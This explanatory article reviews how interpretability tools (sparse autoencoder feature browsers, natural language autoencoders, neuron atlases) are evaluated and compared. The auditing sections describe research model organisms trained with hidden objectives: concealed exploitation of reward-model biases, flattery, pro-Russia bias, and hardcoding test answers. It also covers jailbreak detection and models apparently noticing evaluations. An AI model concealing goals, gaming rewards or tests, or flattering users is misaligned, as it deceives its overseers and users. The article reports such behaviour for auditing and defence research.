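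Drafts took an average of 3.22 minutes with the sliders and 5.72 minutes with typing, and everyone found the sliders less mentally demanding. People felt equally successful with both, but their own ratings don't establish that the texts were equally good. They were also unsure whether a slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. Steering an SAE feature can also change things its label doesn't describe, so a study of a steering panel should measure these side effects directly.

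Even comparisons with rival tools can rely on users' opinions. *NeuroViz* (2026) uses opinions on usability, workload and trust to compare six established tools with one for visualising how networks learn.

### A stronger test

A better study of feature browsers would use features whose behaviour the researchers already know. They could choose 40 features, measure their activations on thousands of new passages and write a label for each that fits the results. For half of the features, they would replace the label with one that fits the top examples but fails elsewhere. For example, if a feature responds to the word "plant" even when it means a factory, the misleading label could be "references to plants". Users would decide whether each label is right and predict which of two new passages activates the feature more.

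The misleading labels matter because a persuasive tool might encourage people to accept every label. Suppose someone uses a full browser to judge ten good labels and ten misleading ones, and accepts all the good ones and six of the misleading ones, for 14 correct answers out of 20. With a simpler tool and another set of the same mix, the same person accepts eight good labels and one misleading one, for 17 correct answers. A study that used only good labels would favour the full browser, by ten correct answers to eight.

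The simpler tool could be a page with only a label and the top examples. Each person would use both tools, with half the people starting on each, and would see different features in each tool so that they couldn't reuse answers they remembered. The researchers would also swap the two sets of features between tools, in case one set was easier.

The study would record time and confidence as well as accuracy. People who say they are 90 per cent sure on average but are right 70 per cent of the time are overconfident by 20 points. A browser that made people faster and more confident but no more accurate would probably do well in a satisfaction survey, even though it would be worse than the simple page for anyone who needs correct answers.

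Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. If people are right about 75 per cent of the time, chance alone gives one person's score on 20 judgements a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The difference between that person's scores with the two tools has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Averaging over 20 people reduces this to about 3, so a true advantage of 10 points would usually be clear. The advantage would vary between people and between features, so a larger sample would be safer, particularly if the study also compared experts with beginners.

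SAEfarer needs a different task because people use it to find the causes of a classifier's mistakes. Researchers could train a classifier on articles in which one stock phrase nearly always goes with the label "Business", then ask people to find out why it misclassifies some Sci/Tech articles. One group would use SAEfarer and another would only read the misclassified articles. The researchers would know the right answer because they had planted the fault. The study would also test the claim in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that auditors who can examine a network directly will be much better at finding rare but serious errors than those who can only test its behaviour.

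## Comparisons with other ways of reading a network

In 2025, Anthropic planted a fault in a language model and had investigators look for it without knowing what it was. The model in this auditing game was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. It tried to get high scores from reward models, the networks that grade a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their biases, and it concealed that it was doing so.

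*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the target model was trained. Its training text included invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases. An auditor could easily notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but had to find the one motive behind dozens of such oddities to win the game.

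### The human teams

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. Between them, the three successful teams used SAE features, searches of the training data, and prompts meant to make the model reveal the objective.

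So people can reach a true and well-hidden finding partly through SAE features. How much the features contributed is unclear, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the dictionary. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the game, later listed it among several cases in which a simple rival method turned out to be strong. In this case, the rival was searching the training data by meaning, which needs no access to the network's activations. (Anyone can now try the game, because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open copy of the target.)

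### AI agents as auditors

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers therefore turned to AI agents, which can start each attempt without that knowledge. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

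These agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented Oxford documents, and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first SAE worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. That would still help someone who can't search the training data directly, but only if the SAE's training data happened to include the right documents.

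Testing on one model can't show much about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models. They trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and used four training methods for each behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

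The agent found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the network. It used a helper model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. SAE features gave little benefit for any of the four kinds of target.

SAE features did help in one case, a model with a bias against AI regulation. The chat-only agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, the agent found it in 8 of 16. If the features made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur about once in 130 comparisons, but the researchers picked this example from many. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

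For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding test answers, the features were relevant but didn't help the agent. One feature concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried the situation that would have exposed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found it with other tools too.

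AuditBench fairly tests whether a list of active features helps an agent, but it only partly tests browsing. Its SAE tool supplied the top features on 50 generic prompts, with incoherent features filtered out. A person with a feature browser could also open a feature's examples, write a new sentence to test it, and look for related features.

### Detecting a known concept or finding an unknown one

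In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used SAEs for a different task, detecting something the researchers had already defined. They wanted to recognise prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. Some of these prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past a model's refusals. The team compared classifiers built on SAE features with a linear probe trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 labelled examples.

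The harder part of the test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks that had not appeared in training and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. The team expected SAE features to have an advantage here because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

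The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set. About 20 features together did well on familiar examples but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also lost accuracy on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

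After this and similar results elsewhere, including AxBench, the team reduced its work on SAEs, though it did not conclude that they were useless. SAE features had helped the team discover that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before running the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could spot such problems about as well.

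Marks objected that the experiment didn't test what it was meant to test. Even a complete dictionary of clear features might not produce classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar data. Another commenter pointed out that the linear probe has an advantage because it can learn whatever direction best separates the labelled examples, while a one-feature classifier must use a direction already in the dictionary. If the network's concept of harm differs slightly from the researchers', a feature could capture that concept accurately and still score worse against their labels.

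A linear probe, though, needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect, such as harmful requests, so it would never reveal a preference for chocolate that nobody had thought to label. One of the DeepMind researchers said in the exchange that most of the good applications of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses. The researcher was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus, but leaned towards thinking it should. The emphasis on discovery fits well with the earlier comparisons on headlines, reviews and speeches, in which SAE features led to more confirmed hypotheses than rival methods.

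Marks thinks reading a network's features is most valuable when people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates the problem. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. Someone could read through its features and switch off those for gender, without collecting biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. Deleting gendered words also worked well, however, so the example was easier than it had looked. Marks accepts that this makes it weaker evidence but thinks the argument still holds.

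### Turning an activation into text

In May 2026 Anthropic published an alternative that has no dictionary. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this text alone. Training adjusts both copies to bring the estimate closer to the original.

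Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA scores 0.7. The Claude NLAs reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

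This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising it for drifting too far during later training. For these summaries, they asked Opus to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. An NLA's explanations may therefore sound like reports of thoughts partly because its first training examples were written that way.

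The method has led to at least one discovery that researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model switched languages. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and the researchers then found such examples. They don't report whether an SAE or a plain search would also have led them to these examples.

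In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the target from the 2025 auditing game to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents. With the NLA and no access to the target's training data, the agent found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

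In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the broader idea of reward model bias. This is the clearest result so far in which another way of reading a network led to a true conclusion that SAE features did not reveal.

The NLA also had the advantage of starting as a copy of the target, whose weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study, whereas the SAE learned only from activations on general text. Some of what the verbalizer wrote may therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activation it was given. This may not matter to someone auditing a real model, who could also start from a copy of it, but it matters to someone who wants to know what a particular activation contains.

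The agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

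Explanations can contain false details, which are easy to believe because they are often close to the passage's subject. For a poem about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about a passage's general theme were right more often than those about names or quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

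The reconstruction score protects only weakly against false statements in an explanation. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but individual cases were noisy. The share of false statements also stayed roughly level during training while the score improved.

Users can check statements about a passage by reading it, but statements about what the model believes are much harder to check. Anthropic found NLA explanations that referred to an evaluation on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The researchers couldn't directly confirm that the model believed it was being tested, so they changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic generally made such explanations rarer, and steering the model towards the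 idea of being tested made them more common. These results support comparing the rates between tests, but not treating 26 per cent as a measurement of how often the model suspects a test.

An SAE feature's label can be just as wrong, but researchers can test it on thousands of new passages because the label and the direction it describes stay fixed. An NLA writes a new explanation for each activation, so a good record on other activations is only weak evidence that a particular sentence is true.

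### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that a dictionary is often unnecessary because the network's own neurons are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October, Nick Cammarata went further and rejected superposition as the reason neurons had seemed confusing.

Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions were also interpretable, but their neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict unrelated concepts sharing a neuron.

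Many neurons that still look mixed may have first detected one pattern, then extended to a related one during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's examples from after training might think its two patterns were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative sides. About 90 per cent of these sides had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 blind test scored 0 out of 14, though the two studies used very different models and ways of judging. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job.

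**The neuron atlas.** Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which added more formal tests and an interactive atlas of neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its many groups of neurons for each token. AI agents experimented on the neurons and described them.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do weak activations matter? | Remove the weakest 92.2 per cent | Prediction loss rises by 2.9 per cent |
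| Does a description predict where a neuron fires? | A judge compares passages that activate it with random text | 95 per cent accuracy |
| Does it predict how strongly? | Replace strong activations with a judge's predictions | Repairs 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Can someone use it to activate the neuron? | Write new text from the description | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text |

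The test with newly written text is the most impressive, because a description that only fitted the old examples would be unlikely to produce record activations. It shows less about what else makes the neuron fire. Like the balanced label tests discussed earlier, the 95 per cent figure could hide many false alarms for a neuron that rarely fires strongly.

To study whether neurons mix several meanings, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neurons that drove them and the later neurons that used them. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Grouping activations this way can show that two kinds of text serve the same purpose in the network even if they look unrelated on a feature page. It also defines "one concept" differently from studies that judged neurons by their examples alone, so the result doesn't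 directly contradict those studies.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires in prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated meanings when judged by what activates it, but only one when judged by its output, because in both cases it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An existing automated description based on its activating text doesn't mention the name.

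Their work, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. This is reassuring for someone studying one prompt, where the context usually determines which meaning applies. It is less helpful for someone who uses the neuron to find documents about the Gospels, because the results would also include documents about password crackers.

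The study also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts. So users may still need a way to group neurons, even if they can interpret each one.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

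### Objections and the case for dictionaries

The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the text its researchers used. Interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so neurons should also be tested on jailbreaks, nonsense, rare malfunctioning tokens, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. The BERT experiment described earlier supports this concern, since its neurons appeared to have different meanings in different datasets.

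Some of the evidence for learned dictionaries still stands after the new work. In Anthropic's small 2023 model, the Arabic feature had no matching neuron. Larger modern models may not spread concepts over neurons in this way, but the example shows that some networks do. Dictionaries can also be used more widely. The neurons in these studies belong to a network's MLP blocks, and a document embedding is only a list of numbers with no such neurons, so the search tools described earlier couldn't simply switch to them.

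Defenders of SAEs now tend to claim less for them than early supporters did. Marks agreed with a commenter who compared them to clustering algorithms, which can make partial sense of data without revealing its true structure. Marks also argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, approximate interpretability should be useful already. Development continues on this basis; for example, Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced turn-averaged SAEs.

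In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now prioritises detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both tasks could still involve dictionaries, but they don't require a complete one.

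### What carries over from a feature browser

Most parts of a feature page work equally well for a neuron. NLAs fit this format less easily because they have no fixed units that could each have a page. Neuronpedia lists them as a separate tool.

| Part of a feature browser | For neurons | For text explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | Same panel, with positive and negative values shown separately | No fixed unit to collect examples for |
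| Raised output tokens | Same panel | No direct equivalent |
| Labels and label scores | Same methods | Reconstruction score and checks for false statements |
| Map | Possible, using the direction each neuron adds | Users can search or cluster the texts |
| Steering | Same method | Edit the text and steer towards the new reconstruction |
| View of one prompt | Same view | The main display: select a token and read its text |

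In one test of steering by editing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the explanation for a line of verse. The model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" in about half its attempts.

A neuron browser doesn't need the second training run that a dictionary does, so it avoids dead features, absorption and a different set of units each time. It still has the problems that come from labels and examples.

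### Which comparisons are on equal terms?

DeepMind's detection experiment used the same model and labelled examples for both methods, so it's a fair comparison for known concepts. AuditBench kept the agent, the targets and the length of the investigation the same, but it included neither neurons nor NLAs. In Anthropic's NLA experiment, the methods used the same layer and were trained on general text, but only the NLA started with what the target model had learned. Goodfire's main figures cover only neurons. To compare neurons with SAE features directly, researchers would need to write descriptions for SAE features from the same model and test them on equally difficult passages.

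An NLA also needs much more computation than an SAE. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. An SAE needs only a small calculation for each activation. If an audit with an NLA took five times as much computation, it would be fair to compare it with five SAE audits. If each SAE audit had a 3 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts would have a 14 per cent chance of finding the answer at least once, about the same as one attempt with the NLA. The auditor would still have to recognise which of the five answers was right.
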